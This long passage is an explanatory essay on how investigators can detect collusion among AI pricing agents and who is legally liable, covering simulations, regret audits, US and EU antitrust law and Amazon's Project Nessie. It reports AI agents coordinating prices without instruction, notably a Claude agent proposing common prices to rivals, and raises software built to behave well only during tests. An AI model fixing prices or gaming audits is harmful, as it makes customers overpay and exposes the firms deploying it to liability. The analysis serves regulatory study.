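In the simulations, researchers could calculate the competitive price because they had chosen the costs and the demand formula. An investigator who finds real pricing agents charging the same price has to estimate both, and then explain the price. The sellers may have made an agreement, their agents may be coordinating tacitly, or the agents may be pricing badly. Customers can overpay in all three cases, but only an agreement violates Section 1 of the Sherman Act.

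### Prices, margins and costs

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* treats market outcomes as the only practical evidence for now. Researchers can't fully trace how a language model arrives at a price, and a high price harms customers whatever the reasoning behind it. The paper therefore looks at whether agents settle on stable prices and how far those prices exceed the competitive benchmark.

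Outside a simulation, the benchmark depends heavily on costs. Suppose an agent charges $12 for a product, and a 1 percent price increase would lose the seller 4 percent of its customers. The formula the Council of Economic Advisers used for rents would put a competing seller's margin at a quarter of its price. If the product costs $9, including $1 for shipping and returns, the competitive price is $12. If shipping and returns are not counted, the cost is $8, the competitive price is about $10.67, and the agent is charging 12.5 percent too much.

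A change in costs can be more revealing. If the wholesale price falls by $1 and three agents don't change their prices for months, it's harder to believe they are competing, but this still doesn't show an agreement. Kovacic, Marshall and colleagues (2011), in *Plus Factors and Agreement in Antitrust Law*, quote an appeals court's view that a few large sellers could lawfully reach "high and rising prices, even as costs remained stable" by following a price leader. The court found it much more suspicious that the same suppliers had kept the same contracts with Alabama municipalities year after year, because it thought they had almost no chance of doing so without communicating.

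An agent may also misjudge costs for reasons unrelated to its rivals. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, multiplied every price and cost in a simulated market by ten, as if the currency had changed. A seller that understood the market would have multiplied its own price by ten too. Six of the seven agents they tested this way did not keep their prices at the same relative position between the competitive and monopoly prices. One small model they had trained charged $0.50 more than its cost, so it charged $1.50 when the competitive price was $1.47 and would have charged $10.50 when the competitive price was $14.70.

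### Forcing a price cut

Prices and profits can look the same whether or not a rival would punish a price cut. Tran and Yu trained a small language model against a rival that always copied its last price, so the model learned that undercutting was pointless. Another copy, trained against a rival that kept undercutting it, learned to match the cuts. When each trained model played against a copy of itself, both pairs charged about twice their cost and earned about 1.5 times the competitive profit.

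Tran and Yu duplicated the whole market, including each agent's history, notes and future random draws, to tell the pairs apart. In one version they forced an agent to cut its price by 10 percent for one round, and in the other they changed nothing. The model trained against the copying rival didn't react to the cut, so cutting was profitable. The model trained against the undercutting rival matched the full cut, and the agent that made the cut lost money. Only four of the nine training runs against the undercutting rival produced this result, and even in those, cuts of up to 5 percent were profitable.

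A seller that lowers its price after a rival does may only be protecting its current profit. In Tran and Yu's market, a seller that ignored the future would lower its price by 29 to 44 cents for every dollar its rival cut. If one agent drops its price from $1.81 to $1.63, ordinary competition therefore explains a cut of about 5 to 8 cents by the other agent, but not a cut of the full 18 cents.

Ordinary price records make it hard to tell coordination from competition. Fish and colleagues found that an agent's price tended to follow its rival's previous price, which they considered consistent with punishment. Tran and Yu later found the same pattern in an agent that had nothing to gain by punishing a rival, because they had told it to care only about the current round.

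Punishing price cuts does not guarantee high prices either. Of the nine untrained models that Tran and Yu tested as pricing agents, only OpenAI's GPT-5.2 punished price cuts. It matched the cuts in full but reached cartel-like prices in just two of its eight runs.

An investigator can also test an agent against different rivals, or with none. Eschenbaum and Meylahn (2026) confirmed in *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* that trained Q-learning programs return to competitive prices when they face unfamiliar rivals. If an agent charges the same high price against every rival, or with no rival at all, coordination is a poor explanation for that price. In a simulated asset market, one of Tran and Yu's trained agents earned as much as a cartel member would, but it traded exactly the same way when it was alone.

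Eschenbaum and Meylahn's test requires no information about costs or demand. The auditor stops two programs from learning, records what each would charge after every possible pair of prices, and maps where prices would go next. If each seller can charge a low, middle or high price, there are nine pairs. In a competitive map, all nine lead straight to both sellers charging the low price. In a collusive map, almost every pair leads there first and then back up to a higher price, because the low prices serve as the punishment.

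Across 1,800 pairs of Q-learning programs, three measures of this structure tracked the profit-gain index fairly well, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.67 in absolute value. But the test misses sellers that would punish a price cut forever, because their map also ends at low prices. In the three-price game, 27 of the 28 solutions that looked competitive contained such a threat. The method would also be hard to use on a language-model agent that sees the last 100 rounds, because with 15 possible prices for each of two sellers, there are 225<sup>100</sup> possible histories.

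Testing real agents is also hard in practice. The investigator needs a realistic copy of the market, and Bichler and colleagues stress that this copy must reproduce more than the model and the prompt, because prices also depend on details such as how much history the agent sees. The investigator may also be unable to repeat a test exactly. When Tran and Yu ran duplicate markets on their own computers without forcing a price cut, the agents gave the same answer 94 to 98 percent of the time. With models reached through OpenAI's servers, the figure was 23 to 45 percent, so they needed many repetitions to separate the effect of a cut from chance.

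A one-round forced price cut can also miss an agent that punishes only large or repeated cuts, or a seller like Eve, who never reacts.

### Auditing the price log

Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, doubt that regulators can rely on such tests. A program can face far more situations in a real market than a tester could try, and a designer could make it behave well only during tests, as Volkswagen did with its emissions software. Reading the code is expensive, and a neural network's code gives little indication of what it will do. Hartline, Long and Zhang propose auditing the records that a program keeps while it sets real prices.

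Their audit measures swap regret, which they call calibrated regret:

regret = average profit after the best replacement for each price − average profit actually earned

Suppose Ann's program charges $10 for a poster on nine days out of ten and $9.90 on the other, which it picks at random. Ben has her on his ignore list and stays at $10. Each poster costs Ann $4. Her log shows that she sells 30 posters a day at $10, for a profit of $180, and 60 a day at $9.90, for a profit of $354. If she had always charged $9.90, she would have made another $174 on nine days out of ten, or about $157 a day on average. This shortfall is her regret, and because of it she fails the audit. The auditor didn't need to see Ben's prices or either seller's code.

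For every round, the log must contain the price, the quantity sold and the probability that the program would choose each possible price. The random trials matter because if Ann had tried $9.90 only on quiet Mondays, the log would understate what she could sell at that price on other days. The original audit required the program to give every possible price some chance in every round. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) dropped this requirement. If a seller never tries a price, the auditor assumes the seller would have sold as much at that price as at the nearest lower price the seller did try, so missing data count against the seller.

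Sellers can be competing even if their prices rise and fall together. Every hotel in a business district knows that demand is higher on weekdays, so each can sensibly charge more on those days without coordinating.

The auditor checks each price separately because a comparison with one fixed price would be too lenient. In an example by Hartline, Long and Zhang, scaled here to dollars, two sellers would charge about $50 and $55 if they competed. Instead, both charge $66, but one recognises customers who won't pay more than $50 and offers them $30. No single price would earn this seller more than the mixture does. But it would earn more by charging $60 whenever it now charges $66, and checking each price separately detects this.

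A seller that keeps its price high can still pass the audit if the auditor is wrong about its costs. The auditor usually knows only a range, and passes the seller if any cost in that range makes its prices look sensible. Ann is easy to catch, because $10 would be her better price only if a poster cost her more than $9.80. When customers have preferences between sellers, a smaller error about costs is enough to let a seller pass. Hartline, Wang and Zhang simulated two Q-learning sellers that usually charged the equivalent of $60 and $65, compared with $50 and $55 under competition. At its true cost of $10, one seller had a regret of about $1.20 a round. If the auditor allowed for a cost of $30, the regret fell to about 30 cents, and the seller would pass if the limit were 60 cents.

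Hartline and colleagues suggest investigating the product's true cost and requiring pricing software to record the cost its user entered. A language-model agent's prompt often contains that figure, so an auditor could compare it with the seller's invoices. If three competing shops had all told their agents that a $30 product cost $40, the invoices would be much more useful than the regret calculation.

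Auditing only one seller may not be enough either, because Finn would pass even though Eve would fail.

Failing the audit doesn't prove an agreement. Regret ignores how rivals would react, so the petrol-station owner who keeps the price up would also fail. So would a seller whose program sets prices badly. Hartline and colleagues accept these results because they are proposing a new standard for pricing software, and they argue that firms can easily obtain algorithms that meet it. Under existing law, a failed audit would be at most one piece of evidence.

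The audit also needs a great deal of data. Suppose a seller has ten possible prices and uses each at least 5 percent of the time. To distinguish a regret of 5 percent of the highest possible revenue from one of 10 percent, with 95 percent confidence, the formula in the 2025 paper requires about 290 million rounds. At one price an hour, that would take 33,000 years. The formula is conservative, and the simulation used only a million rounds, but even a million would take 114 years at that rate. The method is better suited to a large online shop that can draw a new price for every customer. Most of the language-model agents in the experiments also gave a single price and no probabilities, so their owners would have to add the random trials.

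### Prompts, messages and reasons

Emails proved the case against Trod and GB eye, and messages between agents could serve the same purpose. In Andon Labs' vending-machine simulation, a Claude Opus 4.6 agent proposed common prices to rival agents. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) reports that the agent later noted that "my pricing coordination worked". The proposal is stronger evidence than the note because it reached the rivals. An investigator would still want to know whether the rivals accepted it and what happened to all the agents' prices.

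Messages don't always affect behaviour. When Tran and Yu let trading agents send one message a round, 79 to 84 percent of the messages from one model proposed acting together. But no agent threatened to punish a rival, and none responded when a rival stopped cooperating. That might not help firms that use such agents in court, where a price agreement still counts as price-fixing even if it is broken. Whether a firm is bound by what its agent wrote is a separate question.

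A prompt is evidence of what the firm wanted. An instruction never to undercut a named competitor resembles GB eye's rule against undercutting Trod, but it shows only one side of a possible deal. It would be much stronger evidence if the competitor had added a matching instruction on the same afternoon. An instruction to "maximise long-run profit" proves very little, because any competing firm might write it.

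*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) emphasises that small changes in a prompt's wording can change prices substantially, so an investigator should also ask for earlier versions of the prompt and the reasons for each change. Keeping a prompt because a competitor had promised to use it too is evidence of an agreement, whereas keeping it because it earned the shop more than another prompt in a test is ordinary business.

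Many agents also write out their reasons before choosing a price. These reasons can lead an investigator to a message or data source worth checking, but Lee and Park (2026) conclude in *Faithful yet Collusive* that stated reasoning is not a sufficient safeguard on its own. Even an accurate explanation may describe something lawful, such as a decision to avoid a price war.

### When every seller uses the same model

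Copies of one model often act alike without communicating, as when 18 of Anthropic's 30 game-building agents chose the same branch name. In another experiment, the company asked agents to write short fiction on any subject, and several chose the title "The Cartographer's Last Commission".

Anthropic explains that agents differ only in the model, the software around it and the information they have received. A language model calculates how likely each possible next word is. Copies with the same input calculate almost the same probabilities, so if one answer is much more likely than the rest, most of them will give it. People's choices in the same situation vary more because they have different memories and habits.

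This makes matching prices weaker evidence of an agreement. Kovacic and colleagues recommend asking how much more likely such evidence would be if the firms had agreed than if they hadn't. Suppose three sellers with an agreement would post the same price 90 percent of the time. Three managers who each picked independently from 20 equally plausible prices would match only once in 400 times. If three copies of a model each had a 60 percent chance of picking the most popular price, the same share as with the branch name, all three would pick it about 22 percent of the time.

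If an investigator initially put the chance of an agreement at 5 percent, the match would raise it to 95 percent for the managers but only 18 percent for the copies. A month of identical prices may add little evidence, because an agent that sees steady sales may just repeat yesterday's price. Thirty matching days could therefore result from one coincidence.

Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more than they did in its experiments, because they will have different histories and won't all run on the same model. An exact price match between different models with different costs and prompts would therefore be harder to dismiss. An investigator can also measure how similarly copies of an agent behave by giving fresh copies the same information many times and counting how often they choose the price in question.

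Similarity between agents can also produce real coordination. If competing shops independently installed a model like the one Tran and Yu trained against an undercutting rival, customers could pay cartel prices even though the shops never made an agreement.

### What the plus factors mean for agents

The Third Circuit lists three types of plus factor: a motive to fix prices, action against self-interest, and evidence that implies a traditional conspiracy. It says the list isn't complete, so courts could also consider tests designed for agents.

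Motive is probably the least useful evidence, since every firm would like higher prices and most owners will tell their agents to maximise profit. A prompt telling an agent to protect its competitors' profits would be more informative, because an independent seller has no obvious reason to want that.

Action against self-interest is easier to examine in agents than in people. A court normally has to estimate what a price cut would have earned, but an investigator can test one on an agent's behalf in a good simulation of the market. If the cut loses money because rivals respond, the agent was serving its owner's interest by keeping the price up. If the cut makes money, an agreement could explain why the agent never tried it, but so could poor pricing, since agents in several experiments overlooked profitable cuts. Poor pricing is a less convincing explanation if the agent readily undercuts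 every seller except the alleged conspirators.

An exchange of nonpublic data is usually stronger evidence, as it was in the hotel cases. Agents might exchange stock levels or next week's prices through a shared vendor, a common database or direct messages, and access logs should show what each one received. An investigator can then rerun the agent without the rival's data. If its price falls, the data helped keep the price up. If the price stays the same, the exchange may still be unlawful, but it doesn't explain the price.

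The opportunity to communicate is weak evidence of coordination when an agent can send email or edit a public listing at any time. The messages it sent are much stronger evidence. Human competitors may have had a conversation that nobody wrote down, but a complete log of an agent's messages can show that it never contacted its rivals. Even then, the firms' employees could have coordinated with each other.

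### Three shops at $49.99

Suppose three online shops each use a pricing agent to sell the same coffee grinder, and all three charge $49.99 throughout April. An investigator would first ask the shops to preserve their records, because some agents overwrite their notes every round, and then request the following.

| Records | Finding that suggests independent pricing | Finding that suggests an agreement |
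|---|---|---|
| Invoices and sales | Margins fit competition, and prices follow costs | Prices ignore a fall in costs, although a cut would have paid (weak evidence alone) |
| Models, prompts and settings, with earlier versions | Same model and similar ordinary prompts | Two shops add instructions not to undercut each other on the same day |
| Everything each agent could read | Public prices only | A rival's planned prices or stock levels |
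| Agents' messages and actions | A complete log with no contact between shops | One agent proposes $49.99 and another accepts |
| Staff emails and vendor's sales material | Each shop chose its agent for its own reasons | Each shop joined because it knew the others would too |
| Price history before April | Shops reached $49.99 at different times, for different reasons | All three moved to $49.99 just after a message |

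Next, the investigator could run each agent 100 times on the information it had on 1 April, with the other shops' prices removed. If an agent chose $49.99 in 70 of those runs, the match would need little further explanation. If it chose that price in only two, the investigator should look more closely at what the agents learned from one another.

The investigator could then run a copy of the market and force one agent to cut its price to $44.99. If the other two matched the cut, that alone would not be suspicious, because the grinders are identical and a competing shop that didn't match could lose most of its customers. It would be stronger evidence of coordination if the other agents cut their prices to a level that cost them money, and then returned to $49.99 once the first agent did.

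Even this result would not prove an agreement. If the logs were complete and contained no contact, no private data and no matching instructions, the best explanation would be tacit coordination, and a claim under Section 1 would probably fail. But if the logs contained a message proposing $49.99 and a reply accepting it, the investigator would have strong evidence of an agreement, even if the agents never punished a price cut.

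## Who is liable when agents coordinate without human instruction?

Suppose the coffee-grinder investigator finds that one shop's agent proposed $49.99 and another's accepted, but nobody at either shop had asked for this or read the messages. A court would have to decide whether the agents' agreement counts as an agreement between their owners. If the logs contain no messages, the court would face the older question of whether sellers can break the law by keeping prices high without agreeing to.

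### The old argument about coordination without agreement

*Anticompetitive Interdependence in “Gullible” Pricing Algorithms* (Schwartz, 2026) traces the American debate to a 1962 article by the law professor Donald Turner, who argued against liability. Turner wrote that when a market has few sellers, each one treats its rivals' likely reactions as "impersonal market facts". A seller in a competitive market also chooses its most profitable price based on everything it knows. If courts punished that reasoning in some markets, firms could not tell where lawful pricing ended.

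Richard Posner replied in 1969 that high prices harm customers in the same way whether or not the sellers agreed on them. He also thought managers knew when they were coordinating, because a sales department always wants to offer discounts and somebody has to keep refusing. If a leading seller stopped refusing, prices would fall for everyone.

Posner later became a federal appeals judge and changed his mind. In 2014 he admitted he had underestimated Turner's doubts about finding a workable remedy. In a 2015 ruling on the price of text messages, he wrote that liability for tacit coordination was not the law "and probably shouldn't be".

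Louis Kaplow argued in 2011 and 2013 that the existing rule, which makes liability depend on communication, excuses some of the most harmful cases. Two petrol stations across the road from each other can keep prices high without talking, while ten stations spread around a town might need to talk. Only the ten would then be liable, although the two will probably keep their prices high for longer. Kaplow also argued that the word "agreement" doesn't require this result. American courts have rejected his reading, partly because they don't know what they would order the two owners to do.

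Software makes remedies easier because a court can order a firm to change a program. The economist Joseph Harrington built a proposal on this in *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2018). Courts look for communication between managers because an understanding between them exists only in their heads, but an investigator can examine a program's strategy directly, by reading the code or by feeding it prices and recording its output. Harrington would prohibit pricing algorithms that reward rivals for keeping prices high and punish them for cutting, without requiring prosecutors to prove an agreement.

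A program that answered every 50-cent cut with a week of selling at cost would probably break Harrington's rule, but Eve would not, because she never reacts to Finn's prices. The rule would also miss many of the Q-learning programs and language-model agents that kept prices high in experiments without punishing anyone. Investigators would have to rely on testing for a language model, because its code contains no readable strategy.

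Others think existing law is enough. Maureen Ohlhausen, who compared algorithms to "a guy named Bob", said in 2017 that firms are free to set prices using any information they can lawfully obtain. Existing law covers the poster sellers, because their emails proved an agreement. But if pricing agents keep prices high without any contact, relying on existing law means accepting those prices. Supporters of this approach think a ban would do more harm by discouraging useful software.

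### Four scenarios for pricing software

Ariel Ezrachi and Maurice Stucke, two competition-law scholars, applied the debate to software in 2015. Regulators and scholars still use their four scenarios:

- **Messenger:** people agree on prices and use software to carry out the agreement, as David Topkins did.
- **Hub and Spoke:** competitors use the same vendor's algorithm to set their prices.
- **Predictable Agent:** each firm separately installs a program that reacts to rivals, expecting that prices will rise if the others do the same.
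- **Digital Eye:** programs learn to coordinate by themselves, and their owners may not know.

The Sherman Act clearly covers the Messenger scenario, and it covers the Hub and Spoke scenario if the competitors agreed with one another. The Predictable Agent scenario involves no agreement, although the owner's intention may matter under another statute. The Digital Eye scenario involves neither agreement nor intention, and Schwartz doubts that any existing antitrust law applies to it.

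Schwartz also considered the Digital Eye infeasible with current systems. That already looks too confident, because language-model agents have coordinated in simulated markets without being told to. Nobody has yet shown this in a real market.

### What Section 5 adds

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act of 1914 might cover the Predictable Agent because it prohibits "unfair methods of competition" and doesn't require an agreement. Only the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can enforce it. The agency can seek an order to stop the conduct, but violators don't face prison, and customers can't use Section 5 to sue for three times their losses.

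Lawyers call a Section 5 claim "standalone" if it concerns conduct that the other antitrust statutes don't cover. The FTC brought such claims for decades, until it lost a series of appeals in the 1980s. The most relevant, *E.I. Du Pont de Nemours & Co. v. FTC* (1984), was about the four makers of a lead additive for petrol. They gave customers advance notice of price increases and quoted prices that included delivery, which made it easier for them to match one another's prices. The FTC did not claim that they had agreed to do this.

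The appeals court ruled for the companies. It held that, without an agreement or other plainly abusive conduct, the FTC had to show that a company had an anticompetitive purpose or no legitimate reason of its own for what it did. This standard is hard to meet with pricing software, because nearly every buyer can say it bought the software to save time or respond to the market.

In 2015 the FTC adopted a narrow policy that largely tied Section 5 to the Sherman Act. It withdrew that policy in 2021 and announced a much broader one in 2022. Under the 2022 policy, strong evidence of harm to competition can make up for weak evidence of abusive conduct, or the reverse. The policy expressly covers practices that make tacit coordination easier. Schwartz argues that the FTC would still need at least signs of anticompetitive intent in most cases, because the courts that ruled against it in the 1980s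 demanded them. The FTC's leadership has changed since 2022, and its current chair, Andrew Ferguson, often dissented from his predecessor's broader use of the agency's powers.

### Project Nessie

The main test of how Section 5 applies to pricing software is the FTC's lawsuit against Amazon, filed in September 2023. Most of the case concerns Amazon's treatment of the outside sellers on its website, but one claim concerns Project Nessie, a program Amazon used to price the goods it sells itself.

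According to the FTC's complaint, as Schwartz describes it, Nessie predicted whether the online store with the lowest price for a product would follow a price increase by Amazon. If the store was likely to follow, Nessie raised Amazon's price, and kept it there if the store did. The FTC says Amazon developed and used the program for about a decade, paused it at times to avoid attention, and made more than $1 billion in extra profit.

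An invented example shows why such a program could pay. Suppose Amazon buys a blender for $24 and sells 100 a day at $30, for a profit of $600. At $33 it would sell 90 a day if the competing store matched the increase, for a profit of $810, but only 40 a day if it didn't, for $360. If Amazon had to keep whatever price it chose, raising it to $33 would be worthwhile only if the chance of the competitor matching it was above 53 percent.

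But Amazon can return to $30 the next morning. A failed increase then costs $240, while a successful one earns an extra $210 a day, or $6,300 over 30 days. The attempt is worthwhile even if the competitor follows only one time in 25. The petrol-station owner who posted a higher price in the morning and took it down by noon was running the same kind of test.

This similarity is a problem for the FTC, because the station owner did nothing illegal. The agency answers that Amazon built Nessie for the "sole purpose" of manipulating other stores into raising their prices. The FTC did not claim that Nessie violated the Sherman Act.

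Amazon strongly disputes this account, GeekWire reported. A company spokesman said in 2023 that Nessie was meant to stop Amazon's price matching from pushing prices unsustainably low, and that Amazon ran it on some products for a few years before scrapping it because it didn't work as intended. If Amazon's documents support this, the company has the kind of legitimate reason that protected the additive makers. Amazon also told the court that the FTC had confused "common retail practices" with anticompetitive conduct, the journalist David Shepardson reported. Amazon (2024) opened a later brief by saying that it matches rivals' discounts and recommends competitively priced offers.

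Judge John Chun of the federal court in Seattle refused to dismiss the FTC's case in September 2024. But he dismissed a few claims by the states that had joined the lawsuit, according to Fortune (2024). The law firm BCLP, which Schwartz cites, called the Nessie claim the first standalone Section 5 claim a federal court had upheld in over 40 years. Chun decided only that the claim could go forward. In March 2025, New Jersey and Pennsylvania permanently lost their state-law claims over what a Law360 headline called Amazon's "price hike project".

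MLex's *US FTC-Amazon antitrust trial pushed back to March 2027* (2025) reports that the trial has moved from October 2026 to 29 March 2027. Chun will decide the case without a jury and has agreed to consider any remedies in separate proceedings, according to Tech Policy Press. On 16 October 2026 Amazon asked him to dismiss part of the case, according to a campaign petition, Action Network's *Tell the FTC and Your State Attorney General*. The FTC filed its own motion the same day. Each side responded on 25 November, and replies are due on 23 December, according to Rhodes (2026), in *Price Fixing*. The trial date may change again. Amazon and the FTC have argued over whether to keep it after a California judge called a January start for another Amazon trial unrealistic, according to Law360's *Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials*.

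Even if the FTC wins, the ruling may not help much in cases about pricing agents. The agency can look for evidence of Amazon's purpose in the records of the people who planned and named a project. An agent told to maximise profit might discover the same tactic by itself, and its owner's records would contain only that instruction.

### Competitors that follow automatically

Nessie could work only if other stores followed Amazon's increases. Schwartz suspects many did because their software was "gullible", meaning it copied competitors' prices without checking whether a lower price would earn more. He proposes this as a fifth scenario, the Gullible Agent, in which programs keep prices high even though nobody intended it.

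Such software is easy to get. Amazon and Walmart both offer sellers a free repricing tool that takes a few clicks to switch on. In a study that Schwartz cites, Chen, Mislove and Wilson found that over a third of 1,600 best-selling products on Amazon very likely had at least one seller whose software tracked competitors' prices. Their data is more than ten years old, so the share may well be higher now.

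In the best-known failure, in 2011, two booksellers' programs set the price of a book about flies based on each other's prices. One set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, while the other set its price at 1.270589 times the first's. Together these rules multiplied both prices by about 1.268 each day, an increase of almost 27 percent. Neither seller noticed for nearly two months, and by then one copy cost $23,698,655.93.

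Nobody would pay that, so the mistake did little harm. But if the book had started at $35 and both sellers had capped their prices at $100, the prices would have reached about that level in five days and stayed there. Customers might have paid it, and neither seller would have had an obvious reason to check the software.

A learning program can also take advantage of competitors that automatically follow its price. If every other seller does this, the program can raise its price without losing customers to them, and it will learn to charge roughly what a monopolist would. Schwartz cites simulations by Wang and colleagues in which a learning program paired with a simple rule produced higher prices than two learning programs did.

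Gullible software also undermines Posner's original argument. He assumed that managers know when they are coordinating, and that a leading seller can end the coordination by refusing to take part. But the owners of the gullible program and the learning program may both be unaware of the coordination. The learning program is also only doing what Turner defended, choosing the best price given how others are likely to react.

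Schwartz doesn't think restrictions on the learning program would work well. Hiding competitors' prices from it would make it much less useful, and it might still infer them from its own sales. Regulators would also struggle to tell whether it had raised a price to get competitors to raise theirs or to find out what customers would pay.

He proposes instead that firms owe a duty of care to make sure their pricing software is not unreasonably gullible. This puts responsibility on someone who can fix the problem, and it doesn't require proof of intent. But a seller who accepted Walmart's default settings may be unable to judge them. Walmart and Amazon could change the settings for all their sellers at once. Schwartz suggests that the FTC could encourage them to do so, but without a new legal duty they could refuse.

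### When an agent makes a promise

AI agents increasingly set prices and make contracts for firms, as PYMNTS's *Antitrust Chronicle* (2026) points out. If agents do make an agreement, the next question is whether it binds their owners. In ordinary cases, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which almost every U.S. state has adopted, allows two programs to form a contract for their owners even if no person knew about it or reviewed the terms. If a shop's agent orders 500 coffee grinders at $30 each from a wholesaler's agent, the shop generally owes $15,000.

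If the shop's agent promises a competitor never to charge less than $49.99, it is less certain that the shop has also joined a price-fixing agreement. Section 1 requires a meeting of minds, not just the outward signs of agreement that are enough for a contract.

One way for a court to attribute the promise to the shop is to treat the agent as a tool, so that the agent's message is the shop's message. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American agency law, takes this view of computer programs. But a tool has no knowledge or intentions of its own that a court could attribute to its owner.

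A court could instead compare the agent to an employee. A company is generally responsible for what its employees do within the scope of their jobs, even when they disobey orders. In *United States v. Hilton Hotels Corp.* (1972), managers at a hotel in Portland, Oregon, had told a purchasing agent not to take part in a boycott of certain suppliers. The employee threatened a supplier anyway, and an appeals court upheld the company's conviction. By the same reasoning, forbidding price-fixing in the prompt would not protect the shop if its agent fixed prices. But the hotel's employee was a person who knew about the boycott, and the court attributed that knowledge to the company.

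The best argument for liability is that the shop chose the agent, gave it the power to set prices and write to competitors, and kept the extra profit. If the shop could escape liability because nobody had read the messages, every firm would have a reason not to read them. But triple damages are a harsh penalty for something none of the shop's staff knew about. A court would probably find the argument for liability more persuasive in a civil case, but no American court seems to have decided the question.

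Singapore's highest court faced a related problem in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), after trading programs had exchanged cryptocurrencies at about 250 times the market price. Most of the judges decided whether one side had known of a mistake by looking at what its programmer had known and intended. This works for the kind of program the court had before it, which always gives the same output for the same input, but less well for a language-model agent, whose owner often can't predict what it will write.

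Criminal liability depends more on what people knew. *United States v. U.S. Gypsum Co.* (1978) was about plasterboard makers that telephoned one another to check the prices they were offering customers. The Supreme Court held that a higher price alone could not make this a crime. Prosecutors also had to prove intent, which they could do by showing that competition had suffered and that the defendants had known the probable consequences of their actions.

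Suppose a manager tests a pricing agent ten times, and in eight tests it proposes a minimum price to competitors. The manager gives it an email account anyway, and it fixes a price. Prosecutors could argue that the manager knew this was a probable consequence. If the manager had instead only heard rumours that the agent did this, and switched off the message log to avoid finding out, prosecutors could argue that deliberate ignorance amounts to knowledge, as the Supreme Court has held in other areas of law. If nobody at the shop had any reason to expect the agent to send such messages, a conviction seems very unlikely.

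A firm's position gets much worse once someone reads the messages. If the manager discovers the promise and leaves the price at $49.99, the shop has knowingly accepted the arrangement, and the case begins to look like an ordinary cartel case.

### Vendors and model developers

A vendor can be liable for its customers' conspiracy even if it doesn't compete with them. Richard Powers, then a senior official in the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, said in 2020 that the department could prosecute both competitors who fixed prices through a common algorithm and the programmer or platform that helped them. The statement, which Schwartz quotes, assumes that the competitors had conspired to use the algorithm to fix prices.

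Liability is harder to determine if only the vendor knows about the coordination, for example because it secretly set each shop's agent never to undercut the vendor's other customers. The shops have not agreed with one another, so there may be no conspiracy for the vendor to join, and under *Gibson* their separate contracts with it may not restrain trade. The vendor may have deceived the shops, but they are unlikely to complain if the coordination raises their profits.

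The developer of the underlying language model is further removed, since it sells the same model to many businesses for many purposes and usually doesn't know which of them compete. The closest guidance may be *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), a case under an anti-terrorism statute. The Supreme Court held that social-media companies had not aided a terrorist attack merely by offering the attackers' organisation the same services as everyone else, even if they knew the organisation used them. A developer could make a similar argument about a model that sometimes fixes prices. The argument would be much weaker if the developer had sold retailers a special version and told them it worked best when their competitors used it too.

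Customers who overpaid may have little chance of recovering money from a developer in other ways. American courts often refuse to award damages for negligence if the only harm is financial. The EU's 2024 product liability directive treats software as a product, but it covers harms such as injury, damaged property and lost data, not overpayment.

Shops whose agents run on the same model might also argue that the agents count as one party, since a single firm can't conspire with itself. This argument should fail because the shops are still separate firms with separate profits, like two competitors that hire the same negotiator.

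### The European answer

European law makes it easier to hold a firm responsible for its agent, but it also requires some form of contact between competitors. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits concerted practices as well as agreements, as British law did in the case of Trod and GB eye. In *Wood Pulp* (1993), the EU's Court of Justice held that parallel prices alone prove a concerted practice only if there is no other plausible explanation. Paper-pulp producers had announced their prices to customers every quarter, and the court accepted that the market could explain why those prices matched.

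*Eturas* (2016) applied the concept of a concerted practice to software. Many Lithuanian travel agencies sold trips through the same online booking system. In August 2009 its administrator told them in a message through the system that discounts would be limited to 3 percent, and then changed the software to apply the limit. Agencies could still give larger discounts, but only by taking extra technical steps.

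The Court of Justice held that if an agency knew about the message, a national court could presume that it had taken part in the plan. The agency could rebut this by showing, for example, that it had publicly objected, told the authorities, or regularly given larger discounts. The Court also held, in a passage Schwartz quotes, that if an agency didn't know about the message, the cap in the software was not enough to make it liable without other evidence that it had tacitly accepted the plan.

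In *VM Remonts*, also from 2016, the court considered coordination by an outsider. Three firms bid to supply food to schools in the Latvian town of Jūrmala. One of them hired a consultant, whose subcontractor also prepared the other two bids and used the first firm's prices to set theirs.

The court treated employees as part of the firm, so their anticompetitive conduct counts as the firm's own. For an independent service provider, it held that a firm is liable if any one of the following is true:

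- The provider was really acting under the firm's direction or control.
- The firm knew of the anticompetitive plan and intended to contribute to it.
- The firm could reasonably have foreseen the plan and was prepared to accept the risk.

The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors extend this reasoning to software. Under the guidelines, a firm can't escape liability by arguing that an algorithm set the price, because the algorithm is under its control, just like an employee or a consultant working under its direction. A shop would therefore be liable for a promise its own agent made, even if no person had read it. The guidelines bind the Commission but not the Court of Justice, which has apparently not yet ruled on an agent that acted without instructions.

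If the agent belongs to an outside vendor, a court might ask what the firm could have foreseen. After so many published experiments, a firm that gives a language-model agent a way to contact its rivals will find it increasingly hard to claim it could not have foreseen price-fixing. European law goes well beyond American criminal law here, and the Commission can also fine firms for infringements committed through negligence.

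Vendors may also be liable. In *AC-Treuhand* (2015), the Court of Justice upheld fines on a consultancy that had organised meetings for cartels of chemical companies, although it sold no chemicals itself. The consultancy knew it was helping the cartels, so the case offers little guidance on whether a developer is liable when it doesn't know how its customers use a model.

*Opinion 26-A-05 of July 17, 2026*, from France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, is mainly about AI agents that help consumers find and buy products, and about the power of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Those three companies together held more than 84 percent of the global market for AI agents in May 2026.

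The Autorité de la concurrence's press release *AI agents* discusses collusion only briefly. Firms and others the authority consulted had raised the risk. The authority replied that the risk was not new, but could become real in online shopping if agents took part in price negotiations. It recommended applying existing law fully before adopting new rules, and trying non-binding guidance first if more was needed. This fits European law fairly well, since agents that negotiate are in contact with each other, but the opinion does little about agents that only watch prices.

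### Messages, public prices and a shared vendor

The table applies these rules to agents that message each other, agents that only watch prices, and agents from one vendor.

| What happened | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Agents agreed on a price in messages, and managers ordered it or knowingly let it continue | Settled: the firms are liable, and prosecutors can bring criminal charges | Settled: the firms are liable |
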